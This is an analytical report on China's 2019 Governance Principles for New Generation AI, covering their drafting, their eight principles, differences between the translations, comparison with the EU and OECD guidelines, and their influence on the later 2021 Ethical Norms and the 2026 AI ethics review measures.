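# China's 2019 Governance Principles for New Generation Artificial Intelligence

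## What do the 2019 principles say, and who wrote them?

The Governance Principles for New Generation Artificial Intelligence (新一代人工智能治理原则) are eight non-binding principles for developing AI in China. An expert committee linked to the country's Ministry of Science and Technology (MOST) published them on 17 June 2019 under the subtitle "Develop Responsible Artificial Intelligence". The eight are harmony and friendliness, fairness and justice, inclusivity and sharing, respect for privacy, security and controllability, shared responsibility, open collaboration, and agile governance.

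The document fills about a page. After a short preamble, the committee calls on "all parties involved in AI development" (人工智能发展相关各方) to follow the principles. That phrase could cover companies, laboratories, ministries and ordinary users, and the committee seldom specifies which of them has to do what. The document includes no penalties, enforcing body or deadline for compliance. The official note accompanying the expert committee's *新一代人工智能治理原则* (2019) describes the document as a framework and a guide to action. Experts interviewed by Zhang (2019) for the state newspaper China Daily, in *Principles set to regulate AI research, applications*, call it an "instructive framework" for scientists and lawmakers.

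The committee, not the ministry, signed the principles, so they have less official standing than they might appear to. The policy database AGORA, in its entry *Governance Principles for a New Generation of Artificial Intelligence* (2019), lists them as "enacted" by the central government, but the entry's summary is more accurate in describing "eight aspirational principles". MOST did support them politically. In October 2019 its vice-minister Li Meng told a Beijing conference that the committee and its principles showed China's basic attitude to responsible AI, 环球网 (2019) reported in *2019北京智源大会在京开幕*.

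### From the 2017 AI plan to the expert committee

The committee's task goes back to the New Generation AI Development Plan of July 2017 (the 2017 AI plan), in which the State Council, China's cabinet, set out to make the country the world's primary AI innovation centre by 2030. Most of the plan is industrial policy, but it also sets a timetable for rules. China would have its first ethical norms and regulations in some areas by 2020, an initial body of AI laws and norms by 2025, and a more comprehensive one by 2030 (translated by Creemers, Webster and colleagues, 2017, in *Full Translation*). The State Council also wanted research on civil and criminal liability, a system for tracing and assigning responsibility, and a code of conduct for people who design AI products.

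An office inside MOST runs the plan, with representatives of 15 ministries and commissions, according to Murphy, a translator at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. This office set up the expert committee, though sources differ on the month. Liu (2019) gives February 2019 in *China issues 8 principles for AI governance*, a report for the state broadcaster CGTN. The American think tank New America (2019) gives March in *Translation: Chinese Expert Group Offers 'Governance Principles' for 'Responsible AI'*, citing the committee's chairman, Xue Lan. The earlier date might come from the office's annual work conference on 15 February, but Murphy's description of that conference doesn't mention a new committee.

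New America lists seven members. Five worked at universities or research institutes:

- Xue Lan, Tsinghua University
- Li Renhan, Shanghai University
- Huang Tiejun, Peking University
- Gao Qiqi, East China University of Political Science and Law
- Zeng Yi, Chinese Academy of Sciences

The other two came from companies to which the principles would apply: Zhou Bowen from the online retailer JD.com, and Yin Qi from Megvii, a facial-recognition company with a surveillance business. No member's listed employer was a regulator or a consumer group. The committee continued after this first job. *Yi ZENG* (2025), a biography from the Singapore Conference on AI (SCAI), still lists Zeng as a member.

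Drafting the principles was the committee's main work for 2019. The official note lists three steps: an online call for suggestions, repeated discussion among experts, and consultation with various parties. It also includes a claim of "broad consensus", but does not give the number of suggestions, name the people consulted or explain what changed as a result. The only outside contributor named in reporting from the time is the investor and AI scientist Kai-Fu Lee, who sent written recommendations to the first meeting, according to New America. The committee finished the principles within about four months of its founding, whichever founding date is right.

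Two other Chinese groups had published similar texts a few weeks earlier. The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence released its Beijing AI Principles on 28 May, and on 31 May an industry alliance with ties to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) released a draft Joint Pledge on self-discipline for public comment. Both the pledge and the Governance Principles use the phrase "secure and controllable" (安全可控). However, *Translation: Chinese AI Alliance Drafts Self-Discipline 'Joint Pledge'* (New America, 2019) connects that phrase with Chinese digital policy in general, so the shared wording is weak evidence that either group borrowed from the other.

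It is much easier to show that the principles borrowed from the 2017 AI plan. The State Council (国务院, 2017) opened its plan by stating that AI "will" (将) profoundly change human social life and the world. The committee reused the Chinese wording in its preamble and changed "will" to "is now" (正在).

### Principles one to four

Two English versions carry the same date as the Chinese text, and they differ in places. DigiChina, a project that translates Chinese technology policy and is now based at Stanford University, produced *Translation* (2019). China Daily published the other, *Governance Principles for the New Generation Artificial Intelligence* (2019), under the committee's name.

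Harmony and friendliness (和谐友好) is the broadest of the eight principles. Under it, AI development should aim at the common well-being of humanity, conform to human values and ethics, and promote "human-machine harmony". It should also rest on the security of society and on respect for what DigiChina translates as human rights, although the Chinese term, 人类权益, is closer to "the rights and interests of humanity". The grammatical subject is "AI development" throughout, so the principle assigns no duty to anyone in particular. The committee distinguished misuse (误用), which should be avoided, from abuse and malicious use (滥用、恶用), which should be prohibited. But it gave no examples of either, and no method for deciding whose values count when people disagree. Zeng Yi hinted at the intended meaning at the launch, when he told Liu that many companies were developing human-centric approaches, whereas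 China would like to promote harmony between humans and ecology.

Under the principle of fairness and justice (公平公正), AI development should protect stakeholders' interests and promote equal opportunity. Developers should improve technology and management to eliminate bias and discrimination (消除偏见和歧视) in data collection, algorithm design, product development and use. The China Daily translation adds "as much as possible" to this requirement, a qualifier that appears in neither the Chinese text nor DigiChina's translation.

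Those four words change the standard. If a lender's scoring model still puts women at a disadvantage after every correction the lender could reasonably make, the lender has fallen short of the Chinese wording but has arguably met the English one. The missing qualifier isn't just a habit of Chinese official style, because the committee used one in the next principle, which asks only for efforts to erase the digital divide (努力消除数字鸿沟).

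Neither version contains a definition of bias or of fairness. Huang Tiejun, the committee member from Peking University, discussed this gap soon afterwards with two co-authors. Wu, Huang and Gong (2020), in *Ethical Principles and Governance Technology Development of AI in China*, list four definitions then in use. An algorithm can count as fair if:

- it makes no explicit use of protected attributes such as race and sex;
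- it gives different groups the same chance of a given decision;
- it treats similar individuals alike;
- its decision would stay the same if a person's protected attribute, and whatever follows causally from it, were different.

They wrote that researchers had not agreed on which of these definitions was best, and in some cases the definitions are incompatible. For example, if two groups of loan applicants differ in average income and a bank approves an equal share of each, it will treat some people with the same income differently. If it looks only at income, it will approve unequal shares. A bank that wants to follow the second principle has to choose a definition itself.

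Inclusivity and sharing (包容共享) is closer to economic policy than to a rule for engineers. The committee names four kinds of development that AI should promote. Green development means saving resources and protecting the environment. Coordinated development means upgrading industries and narrowing the gaps between regions. Inclusive development means providing AI education and helping disadvantaged groups adapt to the technology. Shared development means avoiding data and platform monopolies. Much of this is work for governments, since no single developer can close the gap between coastal and inland provinces. The part on monopolies is relevant to large platforms, including JD.com. But the committee did not set a market share at which a platform becomes a monopoly, or a limit on the energy or materials that an AI system may consume.

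Respect for privacy (尊重隐私) has more practical content. Under it, AI development should fully protect the individual's right to know and right to choose. There should be boundaries and rules for collecting, storing, processing and using personal information, and better ways for people to withdraw permission. The committee did not specify what the boundaries are or who sets them. It did not say, for instance, whether a company must retrain a model after someone withdraws their data, or whether public authorities must follow the same limits as companies.

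The principle ends by opposing theft, tampering, leaks and "other illegal" collection or use of personal information, so its force depends on what other laws make illegal. The Chinese verb is 反对, "oppose", but the China Daily version says "strictly prohibited". That version is therefore softer than the original on bias but harder on data theft, which makes a deliberate policy of softening the text for foreign readers unlikely. Loose translation is enough to explain both differences.

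### The fifth principle: secure and controllable

The fifth principle (安全可控) is the most technical, and its first word, 安全, is ambiguous. It covers both safety, meaning freedom from accidents and malfunctions, and security, meaning protection against hostile acts. DigiChina's translation mostly keeps both senses with "safe/secure", while the China Daily version uses "safety". Wu and colleagues illustrate a safety failure with a fatal crash in China, in which a Tesla's automated driving system failed to recognise a road sweeper, and a security failure with an attacker who makes small changes to an image so that a car's vision system overlooks a pedestrian. The same word also appears in the first principle for the security of society (社会安全) and in the 2017 AI plan for national security (国家安全). A reader therefore cannot tell from the word alone whether an "AI 安全 assessment" checks for malfunctions,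 hackers or threats to public order.

Under the main sentence of the principle, AI systems should "continuously improve" (不断提升) their transparency, explainability, reliability and controllability, and "gradually achieve" (逐步实现) a state in which people can audit them, supervise them, trace what they did and trust them. Both verbs describe a direction, and the committee did not say how explainable a system must be before a hospital may use it, or by what year an auditor must be able to inspect it. A company meets the first requirement if its model is slightly less opaque than last year's, even if the model is still very opaque. A company whose model nobody can audit can still claim to be making progress toward the second. "Achieve" at least implies an endpoint. The China Daily version loses that implication because it uses only comparatives, with systems becoming "more traceable" and "easier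 to audit and monitor".

The state of the technology in 2019 may explain the caution. Wu and two colleagues judged the main methods for checking a neural network immature for large deep-learning systems, and they found little research on tracing an AI system's data and decisions. Testers can feed a network deliberately misleading inputs, but they cannot try every possible one. Formal verification, a mathematical proof that a network will behave as specified, avoids that problem in principle, but verifying even simple properties is NP-complete, meaning that no known method can do it efficiently in every case as networks grow. A fixed threshold would probably have excluded many of the systems that the State Council wanted Chinese companies to build.

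Technical limits do not explain, however, why the committee did not say to whom a system should be transparent. Wu and colleagues distinguish several audiences. Someone who has been refused a loan needs the reasons for that decision, an engineer needs to find the fault in the model, and a government investigator needs evidence of how the system evolved. An explanation that helps one of them may be useless to another.

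On controllability, the committee also did not say who should have control or what they should be able to do with it. The industry alliance was more specific in its draft Joint Pledge. Under the fifth article, in DigiChina's *Translation* (2019), humans can supervise a system and promptly take it over. The expert committee added a right to halt an AI system at any time only in its later Ethical Norms, which MOST published as *《新一代人工智能伦理规范》发布* (2021).

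The rest of the fifth principle covers robustness, a system's ability to keep working under unusual or hostile conditions, and the capacity to assess and control AI risks. The committee took the wording on risk word for word from the State Council's 2017 AI plan: 形成人工智能安全评估和管控能力, "form AI security assessment and control capabilities". The plan sets this as a national goal for 2025. The principle gives no date and doesn't make clear who is responsible, because the sentence is about AI systems in general, while building such a capacity is a job for a regulator, a laboratory or a company.

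### Principles six to eight

The principle of shared responsibility (共担责任) begins by calling for developers, users and other parties to have a strong sense of social responsibility and self-discipline, and to strictly obey laws, ethics and technical standards. Any legal force this part has comes from laws that people must already obey. Zeng Yi did not expect good intentions to be enough. He told Zhang that many AI scientists and engineers have no training in judging the long-term effects of their work, and he called education the key to putting the principles into practice.

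The committee then calls for an accountability mechanism that clarifies the responsibilities of developers (研发者), users (使用者) and 受用者. The last term roughly means those on the receiving end of a system's use. DigiChina translates it as "beneficiaries", while the China Daily version uses the vaguer "relevant parties". If a doctor relies on diagnostic software bought by a hospital and misses a tumour, the software company is a developer, the hospital and the doctor are users, and the patient seems to be a 受用者. All of them, including the patient, have some responsibility under the sixth principle, but it does not specify how a court should divide the damages. The committee did not say whether the patient must prove that somebody was at fault, or whether the company can shift liability to the hospital by contract.

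The State Council had listed civil and criminal liability as a subject for research in 2017, and the sixth principle does little to advance that work. The industry alliance's draft pledge goes somewhat further. It includes a commitment to define duties at each stage, from research to operation, so that the responsible party can be identified promptly when harm occurs, and it encourages new forms of insurance to spread the cost.

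One duty in the sixth principle is that whoever applies AI should respect people's right to know and tell them about possible risks and effects. The Chinese text doesn't specify when to tell them, but the China Daily version adds "in advance". The difference matters a lot to a patient or a borrower, because a warning after the decision comes too late for them to make a choice.

Open collaboration (开放协作) is addressed to the widest range of groups. The committee encourages international organisations, governments, research institutes, schools, companies, social organisations and the public to work together across disciplines and borders. It wants a broadly supported international framework for AI governance, with common standards, provided that each country's own principles and practices are fully respected. These two aims can conflict. For example, a common standard on facial recognition would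 have to restrict what some governments already do, and the committee did not say which aim should take priority.

China had its own reasons to help write such standards. In its 2017 AI plan, the State Council encouraged Chinese companies to join or lead work on international standards, partly to help them sell their products abroad. Zeng Yi gave a more cooperative reason at the launch. He told Zhang that some 40 countries and international organisations had already published AI guidelines, and that China needed to join the conversation so that all sides could learn from one another.

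Agile governance (敏捷治理), the eighth principle, is about finding and fixing risks quickly as the technology changes, without waiting for complete rules. It also calls for continued research on the potential risks of more advanced AI.

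## How do they compare with European and OECD principles?

Two sets of Western AI principles came out in the ten weeks before the Chinese one. On 8 April 2019, the High-Level Expert Group on AI presented its Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI (the EU guidelines). Ó Fathaigh notes in *High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence publishes Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* (2019) that the European Commission set up the group, but the group worked independently. On 22 May, ministers meeting at the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy democracies, adopted five principles for everyone who develops or operates AI and five recommendations for governments.

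None of the three texts is binding, but the Western ones came with more follow-up. According to the European Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019), the expert group's first draft drew more than 500 comments. The group also wrote a checklist for testing an AI system against each of its seven requirements. Organisations tried the checklist for five months, and the group published a final version in July 2020. The OECD's *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019) required a committee to report on progress within five years, and governments that sign up are expected to do their utmost to carry it out. The Chinese committee published no checklist with its principles and set no date for a review.

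The EU guidelines run to 41 pages and the Chinese text to about one, so a topic's absence from the Chinese text is only weak evidence that the committee rejected it.

| Theme | Governance Principles | EU guidelines | OECD principles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Well-being | Common well-being of humanity; green development | Benefit to all people, including future generations | Good outcomes for people and planet; inclusive growth |
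| Fairness | Eliminate bias and discrimination; equal opportunity | Avoid unfair bias; access regardless of disability | Non-discrimination, equality, social justice |
| Privacy | Right to know and choose; withdrawal of permission | Data protection, data quality, legitimate access | Privacy and data protection |
| Safety | Robustness; capacity to assess and control risks | Resilience, accuracy, a fallback plan | No unreasonable safety risk, even under foreseeable misuse |
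| Transparency | "Continuously improve"; tell people about risks | Traceability; explanations suited to the audience | Information that lets people understand an outcome |
| Accountability | Define the responsibilities of each party | Audits; accessible redress | Responsibility according to role; a way to challenge outcomes |
| Human oversight | Controllability, with no named controller | Three forms of human oversight | Safeguards such as capacity for human determination |
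| Rights and democracy | Humanity's "rights and interests"; no mention of democracy | Fundamental rights; a democratic society | Rule of law, human rights, democratic values |
| Competition and regional gaps | Avoid monopolies; narrow gaps between regions | Not among the seven requirements | Governments encourage competition; no regional goal |
| International cooperation | Common framework that respects national practices | Not among the seven requirements | Shared knowledge, technical standards and metrics |

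### Shared headings, different contents

Most of the headings overlap, as they do in many AI principles. Fung and Etienne (2021), in *Confucius, Cyberpunk and Mr. Science*, compare the Chinese principles with the EU guidelines and cite two broader surveys. Jobin and colleagues sorted the contents of 84 documents into 11 clusters. Fjeld and colleagues found eight themes across 36 documents and suggested that these might form a "normative core". Fung and Etienne object that countries can adopt the same principle and mean different things by it. Counting shared themes can't show whether they do, because two privacy clauses would count as a match even if one restrained the police and the other only companies.

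The principles in the table differ most in practice on how people can contest a decision. If a bank's software rejects a loan application, the applicant should get plain information under the OECD principles about the factors behind the decision so that she can challenge it. The EU expert group also asked for accessible redress. Under the Chinese principles, the bank should tell her about possible risks and effects, and there should be clear rules on who is responsible, but the committee didn't mention appeals or redress.

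Fung and Etienne trace the differences to two traditions. They say the European group starts from the individual and tries to prevent specific harms, which they connect with the Enlightenment and Europe's experience of totalitarianism. They say the Chinese committee sets a direction for AI to improve society as a whole, which they connect with Confucian ideas of virtuous government. Their main example is fairness. The Europeans wrote about gender, ethnicity and disability, while the Chinese committee wrote about upgrading industries, narrowing regional gaps and preventing data monopolies. However, the example takes these Chinese goals from the third principle and leaves out the second, which is about bias and discrimination.

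They also call the word "promote" omnipresent in the Chinese text. This is true of the preamble and the first three principles, where the verb 促进 appears eight times. But the principles on privacy, security and responsibility contain neither that verb nor its near-synonym 推动.

The claim that the Chinese wording is softer is only half right. One example contrasts the European "must be fair" with a Chinese demand to eliminate discrimination "as much as possible", but that qualifier appears only in the China Daily translation. The other example is accurate, since Chinese systems need only "continuously improve" their transparency. The European "must" is also less strict than it sounds. The guidelines are voluntary, and how much explanation they require depends on the context and on how serious a mistake would be, according to the summary *European Commission's Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy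 AI* (2019).

The doctoral dissertation *Toward Responsible and Beneficial AI* (Du, 2025) compares documents from the EU, the United States, China and the engineering body IEEE, published between 2017 and 2024. Du coded them under six headings, including ethical principles and risk management. In the Chinese documents, binding legislation accounted for 37.9% of the mentions of regulatory approaches. Du calls China's model state-centric and the EU's rights-based. These findings reflect China's later laws more than the eight voluntary principles of 2019.

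It is uncertain whether the Chinese committee borrowed from the Europeans. The Berlin-based China institute MERICS (2021), in *Lofty principles, conflicting incentives*, takes the close resemblance as a sign that Chinese researchers were already looking to European ideas. This is plausible, since the EU group's draft had been public since December 2018, but headings this common could have come from many places. Wu and colleagues, one of whom sat on the committee, cited the EU guidelines in an article they submitted in September 2019. That was three months after the principles came out, so the citation doesn't show that the committee used the guidelines when drafting them.

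### "Human rights" in translation

Both English versions of the first principle translate 人类权益, literally "humankind's rights and interests", as "human rights". The committee did not use 人权, the usual Chinese term for human rights.

The wording affects who holds the right. The OECD ministers cited the Universal Declaration of 1948, under which human rights belong to each person. The "rights and interests of humankind" in the Chinese principles could belong to everyone together, and officials can weigh interests against one another more easily than rights. For example, a city might use cameras to track one ethnic minority and argue that this reduces crime for millions of other residents. A member of the minority can object on human-rights grounds however large the benefit, but if only humanity's interests count, the city can reply that most people are better off.

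The rest of the Chinese text makes a purely collective reading doubtful, though. The committee used 权益 for the rights and interests of stakeholders in the second principle, and gave individuals (个人) the right to know and to choose in the fourth. In the sixth, it wrote of 人类知情权, literally "humankind's right to know", when it asked those who apply AI to tell people about the risks. Only particular people can receive such a warning, so 人类 seems to mean "people" there. "People's rights and interests" is therefore a reasonable translation in the first principle too. It is weaker than "human rights" but can still cover individuals.

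MERICS warned European readers that the reference to "human rights" did not imply support for liberal democratic values. The committee never used that term in the Chinese text, so the warning was almost unnecessary.

The first principle also makes societal security a condition of AI development, alongside respect for these rights and interests. The committee did not explain which takes priority if they conflict. MERICS interprets "societal security" to mean stability and putting collective well-being, as the Communist Party defines it, ahead of individual freedom.

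*Algorithmic accountability*, by the digital-rights organisation Access Now, describes how the EU expert group based its four ethical principles on human rights. The principles are respect for human autonomy, prevention of harm, fairness and explicability. The group accepted that they can conflict, for example in predictive policing, where preventing harm may restrict people's autonomy. But unlike the Chinese committee, it treated some rights, such as human dignity, as "absolute", meaning that no benefit can outweigh them.

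### Harmony and human-centred AI

The EU expert group wanted AI to "support human autonomy and decision-making", as quoted in PANELFIT's *Human agency and oversight*. The group named three forms of oversight. A person can take part in each decision (human-in-the-loop), monitor the system as it runs (human-on-the-loop), or decide whether and how to use it (human-in-command).

The Chinese committee called for "human-machine harmony" (人机和谐) but did not define it. Zeng Yi overstated the difference when he contrasted harmony between humans and ecology with human-centric AI at the launch. The committee's position is human-centred too, since its goal for AI is the well-being of humanity and its standard is human values. The EU group, meanwhile, asked that AI systems take account of the environment and "other living beings".

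Harmony can mean several things. According to MERICS, it means a positive symbiosis between humans and machines in the Harmonious Artificial Intelligence Principles, a separate set whose drafting Zeng led. Fung and Etienne connect it with a Confucian ideal of balance, which people reach by controlling extreme passions and avoiding conflict. MERICS also suggests that the reference to harmony may indicate an intention to prepare society for more monitoring, because the State Council called for "public opinion guidance" in its 2017 AI plan. The principles don't rule this out, but one undefined phrase is weak evidence for it.

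The difference matters most when a person and a machine disagree. If a doctor rejects a diagnosis made by a hospital's software, the doctor's judgement should prevail under the EU guidelines, because the software is meant to support human decisions. The Chinese principles' appeal to harmony doesn't settle which of the two to follow.

### National practices and shared values

Under the second OECD principle, organisations and individuals active in AI should respect "the rule of law, human rights and democratic values". Their safeguards can vary with the context and the state of the technology, but the values stay the same. The seventh Chinese principle allows more variation because it requires an international framework to fully respect each country's principles as well as its practices.

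Neither side has moved closer to the other's wording. The Chinese government repeated the clause on national principles and practices in a 2022 position paper on AI ethics, which the grant proposal *China's Incoming AI Ethics Leadership Push* quotes. The OECD has since changed the title of its second principle from "Human-centred values and fairness" to "Human rights and democratic values, including fairness and privacy". By December 2023, eight countries outside the OECD, including Brazil, Egypt and Singapore but not China, had joined its 38 members in adopting the Recommendation.

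China did, however, endorse AI principles drawn from the OECD's. Leaders of the G20 group of large economies welcomed them at the Osaka summit in June 2019, the same month the committee published the Governance Principles, and MERICS points out that China signed on as a G20 member. MERICS finds China's absence from the OECD principles unsurprising, given their emphasis on democracy and human rights, but the G20 endorsement complicates that explanation. China may have been more willing to support a text in a forum where it is a full member. MERICS wants the EU to keep pressing Beijing to respect what it endorsed, but the G20 principles are also non-binding, so the pressure can only be political.

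### Surveillance, ethnic profiling and Megvii

The main criticism of the Governance Principles is that they exist alongside the government's use of AI for mass surveillance and ethnic profiling. In Xinjiang, the authorities use AI alongside conventional policing to repress Uighurs and other minorities, although people still decide whom to designate as a terrorist. In 2021, MERICS put the number of Muslims in detention camps there at a million or more. Several video-surveillance projects across China have required software that can detect Uighurs.

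This criticism also applies to the committee, because one of its seven members was an executive at Megvii. MERICS lists Megvii, along with Yitu, SenseTime and CloudWalk, among companies "associated with" developing software for tracking minorities. The charge is vague, and MERICS gives no evidence that the executive weakened any of the principles. Still, someone from a company with a commercial interest in surveillance helped write a principle against discrimination, and the official account of the drafting does not mention how the committee handled the conflict of interest. Megvii also created its own AI ethics committee to advise its board, but one of the listed members says he never joined.

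On a plain reading, the principles forbid ethnic profiling. The first principle prohibits abuse, and the second covers discrimination in the use of AI as well as in its design. But a developer could read the second principle narrowly, as requiring only balanced data and accurate results, build a Uighur detector that makes few errors, and call it unbiased. For this reason, MERICS argues that the ethical problem goes far beyond algorithmic bias. Officials could also justify such a system by appealing to the security of society.

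China's leaders would deny being inconsistent. In the official view, as MERICS describes it, national security and stability are the highest collective goods and take priority over privacy, transparency and individual rights. The state can then consistently protect the majority from harmful AI while using AI against a group that the party considers a terrorist threat. This may answer the charge of hypocrisy, but it also means that the principles do not protect people in that group, which is a more serious problem.

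MERICS accepts that many Chinese scholars are sincerely concerned about AI ethics. Duan Weiwen of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences advocates public oversight, and Guo Rui of Renmin University wants companies to set up ethics committees. Ordinary citizens have objected to facial recognition. One man sued a Hangzhou wildlife park in 2019 for introducing it at the entrance, and won. In a survey that year, more than 70% of respondents were worried about privacy violations as the technology spread.

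These findings fit poorly with Fung and Etienne's claim that Chinese citizens readily accept the state's full access to their data. Fung and Etienne cite a 2018 survey in which around 70% of Chinese respondents said they trusted AI, but someone can trust AI in general and still object to a camera at a park gate. But public pressure has worked mainly against companies. MERICS found that the government kept nearly unrestrained power to collect and use personal data for policing.

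Other countries also fall short of their principles. *Artificial Intelligence Governance and Ethics* (2019), an international comparison, found that the Chinese initiatives, like AI ethics guidelines elsewhere, lacked legal enforcement. Fung and Etienne cite a study by the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, in which 51% of advanced democracies used AI surveillance, compared with 37% of closed autocracies. But these figures count a democracy with one small system the same as China, and they don't distinguish traffic monitoring from ethnic profiling. MERICS agrees that the gap between principle and practice is not unique to China, but considers it particularly wide there because the party sees AI as a core means of achieving its vision of government, in which state control and political security come before individual rights.

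## Which later Chinese rules took them up?

The Governance Principles clearly influenced one later document, the Ethical Norms of 2021, and probably indirectly influenced the AI ethics review rules of 2026. There is little sign that the Principles shaped China's binding rules on recommendation algorithms, deepfakes and chatbots.

The best evidence that later drafters used the principles is a citation in which they say they are putting the principles into practice. Shared wording is weaker evidence, because both groups could have taken the phrase from a third document. If the same people or ministry wrote both texts, that shows the drafters knew the principles, but not that they used them.

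The main rival explanation is the 2017 AI plan, whose calls for ethical norms, safety assessment and liability research could have led officials to write similar rules even without the principles. Officials who later used the phrase "secure and controllable" may also have been following Xi Jinping, who called in a 2018 speech for AI that is safe, reliable and controllable, according to *China's AI Regulations and How They Get Made* (Sheehan, 2023).

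### The Ethical Norms of 2021

The expert committee published its Ethical Norms on 25 September 2021. Its preamble lists implementing the 2017 AI plan and "refining and implementing" (细化落实) the Governance Principles among the document's aims. This is a direct citation, but of the committee's own work, so it shows that the committee continued its project, not that other parts of the government adopted it.

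The Norms contain six basic requirements and 18 specific ones, which the committee divided among those who manage, develop, supply and use AI. This makes them clearer than the principles about who has to do what. Suppliers, for example, should tell users when a product uses AI and prepare plans to compensate for losses. The managers include officials who make AI policy, and they must not use their power to violate people's lawful rights.

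Article 12 and the fifth principle match most closely in wording. In 2021 the committee repeated, in the same order, all eight qualities it had wanted AI systems to have, from transparency to trustworthiness, and added comprehensibility, verifiability and predictability. It kept the word "gradually" and still set no deadline.

Elsewhere the committee softened some of its demands. The second principle calls for eliminating bias and discrimination, but under Article 13 developers should avoid possible bias and "strive to achieve" (努力实现) fairness and non-discrimination. China Daily had wrongly added a similar qualifier to its translation of the principles. The committee had also prohibited abuse (滥用), but now said people should avoid it. But it explicitly mentioned respect for human rights (人权), a term missing from the principles, although it also asked people to comply with national or regional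 ethics.

Xue Lan, the committee's chairman, hoped that companies and officials would use the Norms. He told Tsinghua University that they gave companies a fairly clear standard and government departments an effective guide. Rebecca Arcesati, an analyst at MERICS, told the South China Morning Post that they were the Chinese government's first specification on AI ethics. The Norms are voluntary, however. In *Ethical Norms for New Generation Artificial Intelligence Released* (2021), translators at Georgetown's CSET point out that the committee specified no punishments or means of enforcement.

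### How ethics review became a duty

MOST had started a broader project before the Norms came out. In July 2021 it released draft opinions on ethics in all of science and technology, which called on universities, laboratories and companies to set up internal review committees. The ministry wanted reviews of research that might endanger human life, social stability, privacy or the environment, according to CSET's *Guiding Opinions on Strengthening the Governance of Science and Technology Ethics* (2021). The Communist Party's Central Committee and the State Council issued the final Opinions in March 2022, and CSET found them very similar to the draft. AI was one of three areas of particular concern, along with medicine and the life sciences.

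The Opinions are linked to the principles by shared authorship at most, since MOST drafted the Opinions and the expert committee is linked to MOST. MOST would not have needed the eight principles to propose that AI laboratories set up ethics committees like those in hospitals.

The trial ethics review measures followed in 2023. Under Article 4, organisations working in the life sciences, medicine or AI must set up an ethics committee if their research touches on ethically sensitive areas. The measures cite the Science and Technology Progress Law and the 2022 Opinions as their legal basis, but not the Governance Principles. They also list five ethical principles of their own, none specific to AI: promoting human well-being, respecting the right to life, fairness and justice, reasonable control of risk, and openness.

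In 2026, ten government bodies, including MIIT, MOST and the CAC, China's internet regulator, adapted this system to AI in the trial Measures for AI Science and Technology Ethics Review and Services (the 2026 Measures). MIIT, the lead issuer, announced them on 3 April, according to Xinhua's *China issues guideline for AI ethics governance* (2026). Article 1 lists the same law, the 2022 Opinions and the 2023 measures as the basis, but not the Governance Principles, the Ethical Norms or the 2017 AI plan. An expert quoted by Yao (2026), in *Guideline Released for Trustworthy AI*, similarly described the 2026 Measures as an extension of the country's science-ethics framework.

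However, the wording also points to a second source, the Ethical Norms. According to Article 1, the Measures should promote "fairness, justice, harmony, safety" (公平、公正、和谐、安全) and responsible innovation. The first four terms appear in the same order in Article 1 of the Ethical Norms, and "responsible innovation" appears in Article 1 of the 2023 measures. Article 3 of the Measures also combines the two sources. It keeps the five ethical principles from 2023 unchanged and adds protecting privacy and security (保护隐私安全) and ensuring controllability and trustworthiness (确保可控可信). Both added phrases are identical to headings in the Ethical Norms. The earlier draft, translated in CSET's *(Trial) Measures for Artificial Intelligence Technology Ethics Management Services*, did not list privacy but included "strengthening accountability", which matches another heading in the Ethical Norms.

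Four such matches make it likely that the drafters borrowed from the Ethical Norms, though one alone could be a coincidence or come from a common source. But none of these phrases appears in the eight principles, so any influence of the principles on the 2026 Measures was probably indirect.

### The review procedure

If a company wants to develop software that sets insulin doses without a doctor's approval, the project leader applies under the 2026 Measures to the company's ethics committee, which must include experts in AI technology, its applications, ethics and law. If the company has no committee, or its committee can't handle the review, an outside service centre can do it. The application covers the algorithm, the sources of data, the intended users, the ethical risks and an emergency plan.

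At least five committee members must attend the review meeting. They have 30 days to approve the project, send it back for changes and another review, or reject it, though they can extend the deadline in complicated cases. The company can appeal within three working days, but the appeal goes to the same committee. After approval, the committee checks the project again at least once a year in most cases, and it can suspend or end the work if the risks change. Projects with no more than everyday risks can go through a simpler review by two members. In a public emergency, the whole review should normally take no more than 72 hours.

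The insulin software would probably also need a second review by outside experts. MIIT and MOST keep a list of work that requires one, and Geopolitechs' *China Issues New Rules on AI Ethics Review and Support* (2026) includes a translation of its three entries:

- systems combining humans and machines that strongly affect behaviour, emotions or health;
- algorithms and applications that can influence public opinion or mobilise society;
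- highly autonomous decision-making systems for situations with safety or health risks.

A provincial authority or central ministry organises the expert review, or has a service centre carry it out. The experts have 30 days to judge whether the first review followed the rules and reached a reasonable conclusion. The company's committee then makes the final decision after considering their opinion. Follow-up checks usually take place at least every six months.

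This is much more demanding than the voluntary 2019 principles, but it relies heavily on the company's own committee. The company sets up and funds the committee but must protect the committee's independence. Patients have no vote and no right of appeal, but the company must keep a channel open for reports of violations.

The Measures also have no penalties of their own. Under Article 32, the authorities punish violations, such as skipping a review, using existing laws on cybersecurity, data security, personal information, and science and technology.

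### Does algorithm filing replace ethics review?

Companies already have to file an algorithm with the CAC's registry if it can influence public opinion or mobilise society. Developers must submit information about their training data and assess the algorithm's security themselves. None of the 37 articles requires companies to submit proof of ethics review when they file an algorithm, although Geopolitechs claims that they must.

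Article 26 allows a company to skip the second, expert review if its work meets two conditions. The work must already be subject to registration, filing or official approval, for example under the rules on recommendation algorithms or generative AI. The authorities' checks under those rules must also cover compliance with ethical requirements. The law firm Han Kun, in *中国人工智能监管法规全景解析* (2026), and SESEC, a European project on Chinese standards, in *China Issues New Regulations on AI Ethics Review for Responsible Development* (2026), read the article in much the same way. The company's own committee must still review the project.

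This exemption could be large, because the second entry on the expert-review list covers almost the same algorithms as the CAC's registry. If filing with the CAC counts as an ethics check, many of these projects could avoid expert review; otherwise, they need both the filing and the review. Article 26 leaves unclear which existing filing procedures qualify.

### The review criteria beside the eight principles

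Article 15 lists six areas that reviewers should focus on. The table sets them beside the closest of the committee's eight principles.

| Review criterion, 2026 | What reviewers check | Closest principle, 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Human well-being | Scientific and social value; whether the benefits justify the risks | Harmony and friendliness |
| Fairness and justice | Choice of training data; steps against bias, discrimination and "algorithmic exploitation" | Fairness and justice |
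| Controllability and trustworthiness | Robustness; whether users can control and intervene; monitoring and emergency plans | Security and controllability |
| Transparency and explainability | Disclosure of purpose, logic and risks; technical steps to improve explainability | Security and controllability; the duty to inform under shared responsibility |
| Traceable responsibility | Logs covering data, algorithms and models; staff qualifications | Shared responsibility; traceability under security and controllability |
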